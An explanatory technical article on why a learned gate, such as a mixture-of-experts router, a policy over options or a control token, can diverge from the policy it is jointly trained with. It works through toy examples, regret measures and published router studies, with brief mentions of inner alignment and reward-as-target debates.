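# Why a gate trained on the same loss as a policy can still diverge from it

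## What a gate is and how it is trained together with a policy

In machine learning, a gate is a learned part of a system that selects or weights other learned parts, called its components, to handle a given input. Many large language models use small networks as gates to pick a few specialised sub-networks, out of dozens or hundreds, for each word or word fragment. Other gates choose among the skills of a game-playing program, or between a long chain of reasoning and a quick answer to a question.

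Developers usually train a gate and its components at the same time and on the same loss. Whether the gate can still diverge from the components depends on how the training works.

### Loss, gradient and joint training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network did on some data. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so it is near zero when the model was almost sure of that word and large when it thought the word unlikely. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using fresh data each time.

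In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, and training raises the total reward it can expect, called the return. Raising a return is the same as lowering a loss with the opposite sign, so "shared objective" refers to both here.

A policy is the learned rule that produces a system's outputs or actions. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses the standard definition from reinforcement learning, in which a policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state the agent can be in. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or fragment) as the action. A gate is also a learned rule that helps determine the output, so "policy" could be read as including it. Here "policy" means the components without the gate, and "whole policy" means the two together.

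Joint training works as follows. An input comes in, the gate scores the components, the selected components do their computation, and the system combines the results into one output. This is the forward pass. One loss grades the output. An algorithm named back-propagation then works backwards from the loss through the steps that led to it, and computes slopes for the gate's parameters and the components' parameters in the same sweep. One update changes them all. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained their gate "by simple back-propagation, along with the rest of the model". With $\Theta$ for the gate's parameters, $W$ for the components' and $L$ for the loss, the update is

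$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \eta_r \nabla_\Theta L(\Theta, W), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla_W L(\Theta, W).$$

The step sizes $\eta_r$ and $\eta$ may differ, but both formulas use the same $L$. In practice, designers often add a term to $L$ that spreads inputs evenly over the components. A hard choice between components is also not differentiable, so training needs a substitute for its gradient.

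*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves that joint training can produce a good gate. The paper constructs a classification problem whose data fall into clusters, and shows that no single two-layer convolutional network can get more than 87.5% of it right. It then gives a gate several such networks to choose from and trains everything by gradient descent on one loss, with a rescaled gradient for the networks and some random noise in the gate's scores. The trained system provably gets nearly 100% right. Each network specialises in at least one cluster, and the gate learns to send each input to a suitable network. The theorem covers only small networks on data built for the purpose, so it does not show that joint training always produces a good gate.

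### From local experts to sparse language models

Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton presented the idea of expert networks under a gate at a summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained such a mixture to tell four vowels apart in the speech of 75 people. It needed about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network of similar size, and only two or three of its four or eight experts stayed in use. In this early work the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Eigen and colleagues with putting several gated mixtures inside one deep network. They themselves made the gate sparse on a large scale, with up to thousands of experts and 137 billion parameters in a layer, but only a handful of experts running for each input. This lets a model hold far more parameters than it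 has to run. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, report over 2,000 training runs in which quality kept improving as they added expert parameters, even when a layer held 128 times as many as it used on any one token. They describe the design as standard in large language models. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, list Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, GLM5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as models that use it. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss runs about 5.1 billion parameters at a time.

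### Four kinds of gate

In a mixture-of-experts language model the gate goes by the name of router. Each layer of the model represents a token as a list of numbers, $x$, and a mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ expert networks $E_1, \dots, E_N$ side by side, of which the router lets $k$ run. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the form that is standard in current open models. The router computes a score for every expert with one learned matrix and a learned offset, keeps the $k$ highest scores, converts those into weights that sum to one, and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions:

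$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k),$$

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and $k = 2$. The first two experts run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two contribute nothing to the layer's output $h$. Real routers choose among more experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Yoon and colleagues examined, has 48 layers and picks 8 experts out of 128. Shen and Henderson found that in three open models the set of active experts changed, on average, at 94% to 100% of tokens.

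In reinforcement learning, the components may be options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as walking to a door. An option has a set of states in which it may start, its own policy, and a termination function that gives the probability of its ending in each state. A "policy over options" picks an option, that option's policy acts until the termination function ends it, and the policy over options picks again. The gate here is the policy over options together with the termination function, because they determine which component runs and for how long. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) explains that committing to stretches of behaviour can help an agent explore and learn long tasks more efficiently, provided that the stretches suit the task. Options do not improve the best behaviour an agent could in principle achieve.

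Bacon and colleagues showed how to learn all of these parts from the task's return, without extra rewards or hand-picked subgoals. Their formula for the termination rule makes an option more likely to end wherever continuing it is worth less than letting the policy over options choose again. In a small grid world of four rooms, the learned options tended to end near the doorways, although the designers had not built in that preference. Training is "joint" in a looser sense here than in a language model, because the options and termination rules follow gradients of the return, while the policy over options in that experiment learned by estimating each option's value. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) makes the division explicit. It uses separate blocks of parameters for the policy over options, the options' own policies and the termination functions, and defines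 one expected return over all of them. Shen and Henderson combine routing with options by treating the set of experts that a layer is allowed to use as an option and training a controller to decide when to switch to another set.

A gate can be as small as one token. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trained a language model to begin each reply with one of two control tokens, one of which commits it to a short answer and the other to a long chain of reasoning. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the control token and $a$ for the rest of the reply, the whole policy factorises as

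$$\pi(c, a \mid x) = \pi(c \mid x)\, \pi(a \mid x, c).$$

The first factor is the gate, and the second contains the components, which are two modes of answering. The same network computes both, so this gate has no parameters of its own, whereas a router has its own matrix. The same reward also trains both. It is 1 for a correct short answer, somewhat less for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer. After training, the model reasoned at length on 13% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, 52% of the problems in the harder MATH-500, and every problem from the AIME 2024 competition.

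The last kind of gate selects part of a text. A selector reads the whole text and passes on a fragment, perhaps a single sentence, and a predictor has to classify the text from that fragment alone. People build such systems for the sake of explanation, because whatever the selector withheld cannot have contributed to the predictor's answer. In the notation of *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), $X$ is the text, $Y$ its correct label, and $M$ a mask of zeros and ones that the selector draws from a distribution $\pi(X)$. The predictor $f$ sees only the masked text $M \circ X$, and training minimises one expected loss over selector and predictor together:

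$$\min_{\pi, f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\, \ell\big(Y, f(M \circ X)\big) \big], \qquad M \sim \pi(X).$$

This stretches the definition of a gate a little, because there is only one component and the choice is about what reaches it. But the learned choice and the learned response to it still share a single loss, which is what matters for divergence.

### A running example

Real systems have too many parts to follow by hand, so this section uses a toy example of a gate with two components, A and B. Type 1 inputs make up 80% of the total, and type 2 inputs make up the other 20%. Component A is good at type 1 and bad at type 2, and B is the reverse.

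| | Loss on type 1 (80% of inputs) | Loss on type 2 (20% of inputs) | Average loss if the gate always picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Component B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The ideal gate sends type 1 to A and type 2 to B, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10. Always choosing A gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28, and always choosing B gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. A gate that chooses A or B at random with equal probability has an average loss of 0.55, halfway between those two.

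These averages assume that the gate picks one component at a time and that the system's loss is that component's loss. If the gate picks component $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that component's loss on the input is $\ell_i$, the expected loss is $\bar{\ell} = \sum_i p_i \ell_i$. Jacobs and colleagues compared this kind of error function with one that blends the experts' outputs first and then computes the loss on the blend. The expected loss tends to assign a single expert to each case, whereas blending tends to use many, because each expert has to cancel the error the others leave. A router with $k$ above 1 blends outputs, so its loss is not a plain average of separate losses, and the toy example is simpler than a language model in that respect.

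When the coin-tossing gate learns, it computes its probabilities from scores with the same exponential formula that the router uses. The slope of the expected loss with respect to component $i$'s score is then $p_i(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})$. On a type 1 input, $\bar{\ell}$ is 0.55, so the slope for A is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.55) = −0.225 and the slope for B is +0.225. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so A's score rises and B's falls. On type 2 inputs, the signs swap. Jacobs and colleagues state the same rule in words, that an expert gains responsibility for a case when it does better than the weighted average on it and loses some when it does worse.

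The same update also trains the experts. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, describe how each expert gets better at the cases in which it already has a large share. A is good at type 1, so the gate gives it a larger share of those cases, and training on them makes it better still. In their experiments with ten vowels, the trained gate nearly always put almost all its weight on one expert per case. When the gate also received the speaker's identity, the mixture sorted the speakers roughly into men, women and children, even though its input didn't include those categories.

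If the losses in the table stayed fixed and the gate could tell the two types apart, repeating this step would move the average loss from 0.55 towards 0.10. In joint training, the losses change as A and B learn, and the gate's choices help determine what each learns next. For example, a gate that sent every input to A would train A on type 2 and give B no further training.

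## The argument that a shared loss rules out divergence

In joint training, one loss drives the updates of both the gate and the components, and it is tempting to conclude that the two cannot come apart. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Only the shared loss changes the gate's parameters during training.
2. Each of those changes follows the gradient of the shared loss.
3. Following the gradient leads to the best attainable combination of gate and components.
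4. Training tries the alternatives that the gate could choose, often enough to tell how good they are.
5. What is best on the training inputs stays best on the inputs that come later.

The conclusion is that the gate makes the choices that are best for the shared objective.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. No other way of choosing among the finished components would lower the average loss, and no other attainable pair of gate and components would do better. Some pairs may be unattainable because the gate is too simple to tell some inputs apart. In the toy example, a gate that could not distinguish type 1 from type 2 could do no better with those two components than to always pick A, for an average loss of 0.28. Better training could not close the gap to 0.10, because the gate's design would be the cause.

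Part of the argument is right even if some of the premises are false. As far as the shared loss goes, the gate and the components are in what game theorists would call a common-interest game, because any change that lowers the loss for one lowers it for the other. This rules out one natural explanation for two parts working badly together, which is that one lowers its own loss by raising the other's. If a gate leaves component B untrained, the reason can't be that a weak B lowers the gate's loss, since a stronger B could never raise the shared loss as long as the gate's choices stayed the same.

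The loss that the gate and the components share is an average, though. If the coin-tossing gate from the toy example changed to always picking A, the average loss would fall from 0.55 to 0.28, but the loss on type 2 inputs, which make up a fifth of the total, would rise from 0.55 to 1.0.

### How each premise can fail

Each premise can be false while the other four are true, and each failure has its own source of divergence.

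| False premise | What goes wrong | Source of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the shared loss changes the gate | An added term, for example one that favours even use of the components, pushes some inputs towards a worse component. | Auxiliary loss |
| 2. Each change follows the gradient | A hard choice has no ordinary gradient, and the substitute that training uses points in a different direction from the one that would lower the loss. | Biased gradient estimator |
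| 3. The gradient leads to the best combination | No small change to the gate or the components lowers the loss, although a large change to both would. | Local optimum |
| 4. Training tries the alternatives | Training hardly ever runs a component on some kind of input, so there is no evidence that it would do better there. | Exploration deficit |
| 5. What is best in training stays best | The gate relies on a pattern that pointed to the right component in training and no longer does. | Distribution shift |

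If a premise of the argument is false, the gate can diverge from the policy, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the designers of the toy system add a term that penalises uneven use of A and B. Because 80% of the inputs are type 1, even use would mean sending some of those to B, at a loss of 1.0 instead of 0.1. If the two types were equally common, the ideal gate would already use A and B equally, so the added term would not raise the loss.

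A gate can fail to move towards a better component because its gradient is wrong or because it lacks data, and the two problems can look the same. But a gate can lack data even when its gradient estimates are right on average. Suppose the toy gate picks B for type 2 inputs with a probability of one in a million. B has the lower loss on these inputs, so the exact gradient of the expected loss favours B, and an estimate based on sampled choices can match that gradient on average. In 10,000 type 2 inputs, however, training has only about a 1% chance of trying B even once.

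The problem is worse in language models, where the experts that a router leaves out don't run. Yoon and colleagues show that the gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to those experts' scores is zero as long as the set of selected experts stays the same. They don't regard this as a bug, since the design is meant to run only a few experts. The gradient adjusts the weights among the experts that ran, but it doesn't measure whether a different set would have done better. Yoon and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that routing changes little after the early part of training.

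Balancing terms can bring neglected experts back into use. But as Yoon and colleagues point out, the usual ones depend only on the router's scores and on how often it uses each expert. They don't depend on what the experts would have computed for a particular token, so they give the router no information about which expert would have lowered the loss on that token. A designer who adds such a term therefore gives up premise 1 and only partly repairs premise 4.

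### The premise about what the designers want

People often draw a stronger conclusion from a shared loss, which is that the gate does what its designers want. That needs a sixth premise, usually left unstated:

6. The shared loss measures what the designers want.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give good reason to doubt it in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They write that reward functions are "rarely perfect", whether people specify them by hand or a system learns them. People's beliefs about how to reach their goals often distort these functions, which then mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means. The reward Fang and colleagues used looks like such a mixture. It favours short correct answers over long ones, presumably because they save computation and not because brevity is valuable in itself.

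If the first five premises are true and the sixth is false, the gate and the components work well together on the wrong task. Removing auxiliary losses or improving the gradient estimates wouldn't help, because training has already minimized the loss.

### Three meanings of divergence

People who say that a gate has diverged don't always specify from what. They may mean the shared objective, in which case other choices, or another attainable gate with other components, would have a lower loss. They may mean the components, in which case the gate's choices don't suit what those components can currently do. Or they may mean the designers' intention, in which case the gate's choices lead to results the designers don't want, whatever the loss.

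In the toy example, a gate that sends type 2 inputs to A has diverged from the components, because A's loss on those inputs is 1.0 and B's is 0.1. It has also diverged from the shared objective, because sending those inputs to B would lower the shared loss.

However, a gate can diverge from the shared objective even when it picks the better component for every input. Suppose the gate has sent every input to A since the start of training. A has reached a loss of 0.5 on type 2, while B has learned nothing and has a loss of 1.0 on everything. A is therefore the better choice for every input, and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If B had learned type 2 as well as it has in the original example, a gate that used both components could reach 0.10. Checking only whether the gate picks the better of the two existing components would not reveal this problem.

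Divergence from the designers' intention is independent of both. Suppose the labels for type 2 inputs are wrong and B has learned to reproduce the errors. Sending these inputs to B gives the lowest loss but produces answers the designers don't want. A faulty gate that sent these inputs to A would have a higher loss but might give more correct answers.

AI safety researchers distinguish between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether the training objective expresses what people want, which is the subject of premise 6. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes inner alignment as being about whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given. This description covers a gate that diverges from the shared objective. The survey also gives a narrower definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et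 al., 2019), which applies only to mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser is a learned model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do best by some objective. It is inner aligned if that objective matches the one that training used to select the model.

Hubinger and colleagues call their work "still only speculative" and say that inner alignment would not be a concern if mesa-optimisers were very unlikely to arise. A gate can diverge from the policy even if it is not a mesa-optimiser. The toy gate can send type 2 inputs to A because its parameters have the wrong values, without any search or objective of its own.

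### Why being trained on a loss is not the same as aiming at it

The training program computes the loss only after the gate has made its choice, and the loss is not one of the gate's inputs. When a language model later writes new text, nobody can compute this loss, because there is no correct next word to compare with. The argument from a shared loss is appealing partly because it is easy to picture the gate as trying to lower the loss, which would make a persistent failure seem strange.

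The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point about reinforcement learning. A model acts, a separate function scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The essay compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none of them was ever given a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters in small steps rather than culling a population, but it shows how selection can produce a behaviour without an incentive.

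Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right. The reward had selected equally for going to the coin and for going right, because the two were the same in training. The same ambiguity can arise with gates. If every type 1 input in training were long and every type 2 input short, a gate that sorted by length would have exactly the same loss as one that sorted by type.

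Another essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes a system that is "optimised" from one that is "optimising". A trained gate is optimised, because gradient descent adjusted its parameters to reduce the loss. Whether the gate is also optimising anything depends on what those parameters compute.

People have long disagreed about how often a trained agent comes to aim at its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward will not become the agent's main aim. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Rewarding an agent for putting rubbish in a bin makes it more likely to do so in similar situations, even if it never thinks about reward. He adds that a similar lesson applies to losses.

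Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. The fact that a process selects for a quantity is therefore not enough to show that its result aims at it. He also considers theorems proving that some learning algorithms reach the best possible policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects behaviour everywhere. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to agents in the real world, because such agents will not try everything. His reply therefore depends on premise 4 being false.

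Critics of the essay answered that a policy's higher reward is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it. An agent that understands its situation well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to do the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent over time. The critics also doubted the comparison with evolution, partly because people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren. Some agents plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it seems natural to say that they aim at reward.

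Turner replied that a higher reward may explain why training should favour such a policy but not how training would reach it, and that an agent does not learn from experiences it hasn't had. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without planning ahead in a model of the environment. He has since become less sceptical that language models could learn to seek reward, because they learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

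The critics make a reasonable case about what training tends to favour in capable agents. But they describe only a tendency, and they assume that training can reach the policy with the higher reward. Premises 3 and 4 are needed to establish that assumption, so the critics' case can't replace them in the argument about gates.

The dispute applies to some gates more than others. A standard router doesn't work out what the loss would be under each choice, so "aims at the loss" is a poor description of it. But the policy over options that Bacon and colleagues trained learned to estimate the return from each option. A gate that picks the option with the highest estimate does aim at the shared objective in a fairly ordinary sense. The gate of Fang and colleagues is harder to classify because the whole language model computes the choice between a short and a long answer.

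Even a gate that optimizes the shared objective can diverge from it. If a policy over options has rarely tried an option, its estimate of that option's value may be far too low, and the policy will then keep choosing a worse option.

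## How to measure a gate's divergence from the shared objective

A system's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss it would have had with better choices. To measure a gate's divergence with regret, one has to decide whether the better case can change only the gate's choices or the components as well.

### Conditional and joint regret

Let $\ell_i(x)$ be the expected loss of component $i$ on input $x$, and let $L(\Theta, W)$ be the system's average loss, with $\Theta$ for the gate's parameters and $W$ for the components', as before. Conditional regret leaves the components as they are and compares the gate with an oracle, an imaginary gate that picks the component with the lowest expected loss on every input:

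$$R_{\text{cond}} = L(\Theta, W) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_i \ell_i(x)\big].$$

Joint regret compares the system with the best attainable pair of gate and components:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = L(\Theta, W) - \min_{\Theta', W'} L(\Theta', W').$$

In the toy example, suppose the best attainable pair has an average loss of 0.10. A gate that always picks A has a loss of 0.28, so both regrets are 0.18. Now suppose A has become a generalist with a loss of 0.25 on everything, while B is untrained and has a loss of 1.0 on everything.

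| System | Loss | Loss with the oracle's choices | Conditional regret | Joint regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists A and B, gate always picks A | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Generalist A and untrained B, gate always picks A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |

The system with the generalist has the lower loss, and its gate makes no mistakes, but the system is harder to repair. Retraining only the gate could reduce the loss of the system with two specialists to 0.10. It would not help the system with the generalist, because B has to learn something before picking it could lower the loss.

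Conditional regret is also much easier to measure. Researchers can freeze a trained model, run the components that the gate did not pick, and compare the losses. To measure joint regret, they would need to know the best attainable pair, which nobody knows for a large model. They can only estimate a lower bound. If another training run of the same design ends with a loss 0.05 lower, the joint regret is at least 0.05. Most of the evidence below is therefore about conditional regret.

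The word "expected" in the definition matters because the next word in a text can vary. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020), which is about picking the best algorithm for each problem, also defines the oracle by expected performance, because an algorithm's result can vary from run to run. Suppose a text continues with "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. Component A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and B does the reverse. Both have an expected loss of about 1.20, so the gate can't choose wrongly and its conditional regret is zero. But someone who looked up the next word before picking a component would have a loss of about 0.11, and might report that the gate had missed an improvement of 1.10, even though that improvement is possible only in hindsight.

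### Rerouting tokens in trained language models

Yoon and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They gave language models hard competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. At each token of a solution, they replaced the router's set of experts at one layer with 32 alternatives in turn, drawn by adding random noise to the router's scores for its 32 highest-scoring experts. Each alternative had as many experts as the router's own set, so it required the same amount of computation. For the router's set and each alternative, they ran the rest of the frozen model and recorded the probability it gave to the solution's next token.

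They sorted the tokens by the average probability under the 32 alternatives. Tokens above 0.9 are "confident", those between 0.5 and 0.9 "ambiguous", and the rest "fragile". The results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B were:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the actual token, router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
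| Probability of the actual token, best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The choice of experts hardly matters on confident tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the gap was only about 3 points, and nearly all of it came from the one-fifth of tokens that are ambiguous or fragile. The gap on fragile tokens was smaller at the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8), where later layers can still make up for a poor choice. On two other sets of competition problems and a set of graduate-level science questions, the fragile-token gap was between 19 and 21 points.

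Three other models had similar gaps on fragile tokens, but their routers did not all rank equally badly:

| Fragile tokens | Router's set was the best | Router's set was in the top ten | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.8% | 36.7% | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 44.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6% | 26.2% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.4% | 59.0% | 20.8 |
| A set picked at random | 3.0% | 30.3% | |

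Yoon and colleagues call the router "uninformative" on fragile tokens, which is about right for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, but OLMoE's router landed in the top ten about twice as often as expected by chance. Qwen3's router was best less often than expected by chance, but in the top ten slightly more often. This may be because its expert set is a compromise, and the noisy variations around it do either clearly better or clearly worse, so one of them usually comes first.

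Yoon and colleagues say the pattern arises because training never computes the loss of the sets the router leaves out. Before looking for a cause, though, one should measure how much of the gap is regret.

### How much of the gap is hindsight

Yoon and colleagues identify the "best" of the 33 sets for a token they already know. They acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where that token was a lucky draw.

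The problem is probably bigger than this suggests, because the models wrote the solutions themselves. If a model samples each token from its own unmodified probabilities, then by Gibbs' inequality no other probabilities can have a lower expected loss on the resulting text. So no set of experts picked before the token was drawn could beat the router's set on average. But the best of 32 sets picked afterwards would beat it on most uncertain tokens, as in the cat and dog example.

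The argument doesn't account for the whole gap. Yoon and colleagues kept only correct solutions, and some sets of experts may really be better at favouring the tokens that lead to correct solutions. The sampling may also have sharpened the model's probabilities, as is common. But such a gap could appear even if the router had no regret, so the 20.4 points are not an estimate of conditional regret.

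Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, show how large such an effect can be when the choice is between whole models. They trained five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in the random seed, and had each version answer each of 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a version got it right at least 10% of the time. An oracle that picked the best version for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more than the best single version. After they randomly shuffled the right and wrong answers to each problem among the five versions, which removed any real difference between them, the oracle's advantage was still 9.6 points on average.

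Cakiroglu and colleagues also picked the best version for each problem using eight of each version's answers, then scored that version on its other eight, which left an advantage of 2.0 points. Their tests can miss small effects: in simulations, they detected a real advantage of about 5 points only half the time. So the five versions may differ a little in what they are good at, but most of the apparent advantage was luck. When they built a set of versions whose strengths did depend on a visible feature of the problem, a trained router recovered 7.9 of the oracle's 14.6 points.

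Nobody has published the same check for the routes in a language model. It would mean picking the set of experts that does best on some continuations of a text, then scoring that set on other continuations of the same text.

### Retraining only the router

Changing the gate and testing the system on new problems avoids hindsight, because the new gate has to choose without knowing the answers. Yoon and colleagues did this with the router in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, using about 2,200 correct solutions for each model. When a token's loss was above 0.1, they sampled other sets of experts and trained the router to prefer the best one if its loss was lower than that of the router's current set. They froze the experts and the other routers, so the update changed only about 0.001% of the model's parameters.

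Yoon and colleagues then tested both models on 60 problems from the AIME competition and 30 from HMMT, with 160 attempts at each problem. From these they estimated the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts would be right. The updated models did slightly better for most values of $K$, but the difference was larger than the statistical uncertainty for only some of them. They present this as a "minimal existence check", not as a way to improve models.

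If the improvement is real, it is better evidence of conditional regret than the gap on fragile tokens, because another setting of the same router did better with the same experts. But the evidence is weak, because Yoon and colleagues report no comparison with a router that had the same amount of ordinary training on the same solutions. Extra training in mathematics may therefore explain part of the gain. The gap on fragile tokens also did not shrink. On the same text, it was 19.2 points before the update and 21.9 after it, and it was 20.5 on text the updated model wrote. After the update, the router's set was the best of the 33 on about 2% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still less often than chance. Either the update removed only a small part of the regret, or most of the gap was not regret.

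### Reweighting the experts that ran

*Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) examined only the weights that a router gives to the experts it has picked. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts at a time, Li kept the router's eight picks and measured how the loss on the text would change if one of them got all the weight. The expert that the router had scored highest was the best choice in 22 of 128 test cases (17.2%). Random picks would average 16 (12.5%), so the difference could easily be luck. Across the eight experts, the correlation between the router's score and the expert's usefulness was 0.03.

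Giving all the weight to the best expert lowered the loss by 0.020. As with the rerouted tokens, this expert could be identified only afterwards. The test also selects the expert that does best alone, whereas the router sets weights for a blend, and an expert can deserve a large share of a blend without being the best on its own.

Li trained predictors to identify the best expert in advance, but they failed. A predictor that also received the upcoming text did no better, so these failures don't show that the gap came entirely from hindsight. The predictors may have been bad, since at least one had only 512 training examples.

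Li succeeded with a small network of about 300,000 parameters that reweights the eight outputs after the experts have run. Li trained it on the ordinary language-modelling loss and left the rest of the model frozen. It lowered the loss by 0.152 on new text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but raised it by 0.017 on C4, a broad collection of web text. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from adapting to Wikipedia rather than from correcting weights that were wrong in general. When Li trained the network on equal parts of both collections, it lowered the loss by 0.194 on WikiText, by only 0.005 on C4, and by 0.061 on newspaper text that it had not trained on.

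The study has a single author and tests only text prediction, not reasoning or other tasks. Li repeated the audit on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with only 24 examples each from WikiText and C4. The router's top expert was the best of six in three WikiText examples and four C4 examples, where chance would give four in each set. Li trained the reweighting network for that model only once, and it helped a little on WikiText and had no clear effect on C4.

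*C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) found larger effects by adjusting the routing weights separately for each test question. It tested OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The oracle version adjusts the weights by gradient descent towards the known right answer, so its score relies heavily on hindsight. The practical version finds similar questions that the model has already answered correctly and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those, without using the test question's answer.

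| Average accuracy | Original routing | Practical method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 66.4% | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| OLMoE | 69.9% | 79.2% | 85.2% |

The paper describes the practical method as capturing around 93% of the oracle. That figure is the method's accuracy divided by the oracle's, and the original routing already reaches 82% by the same measure. The method closed about 56% of the accuracy gap between the original routing and the oracle for DeepSeekMoE, and about 61% for OLMoE.

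Gains of 8 and 9 points without the answers are hard to attribute to hindsight. But the method has access to a store of solved questions that the router never had, and benchmark accuracy is not the loss that the router and experts were trained on. The result therefore shows that better weights exist and can be found with more information, but not that training failed to find the best router for the shared loss.

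### Gates that are too simple or see too little

A gate can have conditional regret even though training went perfectly, because the oracle in the definition can do things that the gate can't. Splitting the regret into two parts makes this visible:

$$R_{\text{cond}} = \underbrace{L(\Theta, W) - \min_{\Theta'} L(\Theta', W)}_{\text{training could remove this}} + \underbrace{\min_{\Theta'} L(\Theta', W) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_i \ell_i(x)\big]}_{\text{the gate's design causes this}}$$

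The minimum over $\Theta'$ covers only gates of the same design with the same inputs. *FedWeave* (2026), a paper on mixtures of experts trained on data spread over many owners, calls a quantity similar to the second part the "router-class approximation gap" and keeps it separate from optimisation error. A toy gate that can't tell type 1 from type 2 still has a conditional regret of 0.18, but all of it is in the second part.

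In language models, the second part may be substantial. A standard router uses one matrix to score each expert separately, but the result depends on how well the selected experts work together. In *Variational Inference, Entropy, and Orthogonality*, Su and Liu (2026) treat the experts' outputs as fixed vectors and ask which $k$ of them can best be combined to match a target. They show that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Scoring the experts one by one is guaranteed to find the best set only if every pair of outputs has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, which is about 0.07 for a router that picks eight. This limit is for the worst case, and in Su and Liu's simulation, scoring one by one still found the best set at similarities well above it.

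A router also has to choose experts before they run, so it can't use their outputs. Li's reweighting network does use them, and when he withheld them, its gain on WikiText fell from 0.152 to 0.012. He did not retrain the network without the outputs, so the comparison exaggerates how much they matter. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt that any router could have achieved the whole gain.

Regret against an oracle is also common when the gate and the components are not trained together. In *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026) studied systems that first pick a family of algorithms for a problem and then an algorithm within that family. The algorithms were fixed, and only the selectors learned. On all five benchmarks, an oracle choice within the family scored 0.012 to 0.13 higher than the learned choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. One should therefore expect positive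 regret from nearly any learned gate, so finding it is weak evidence that joint training went wrong.

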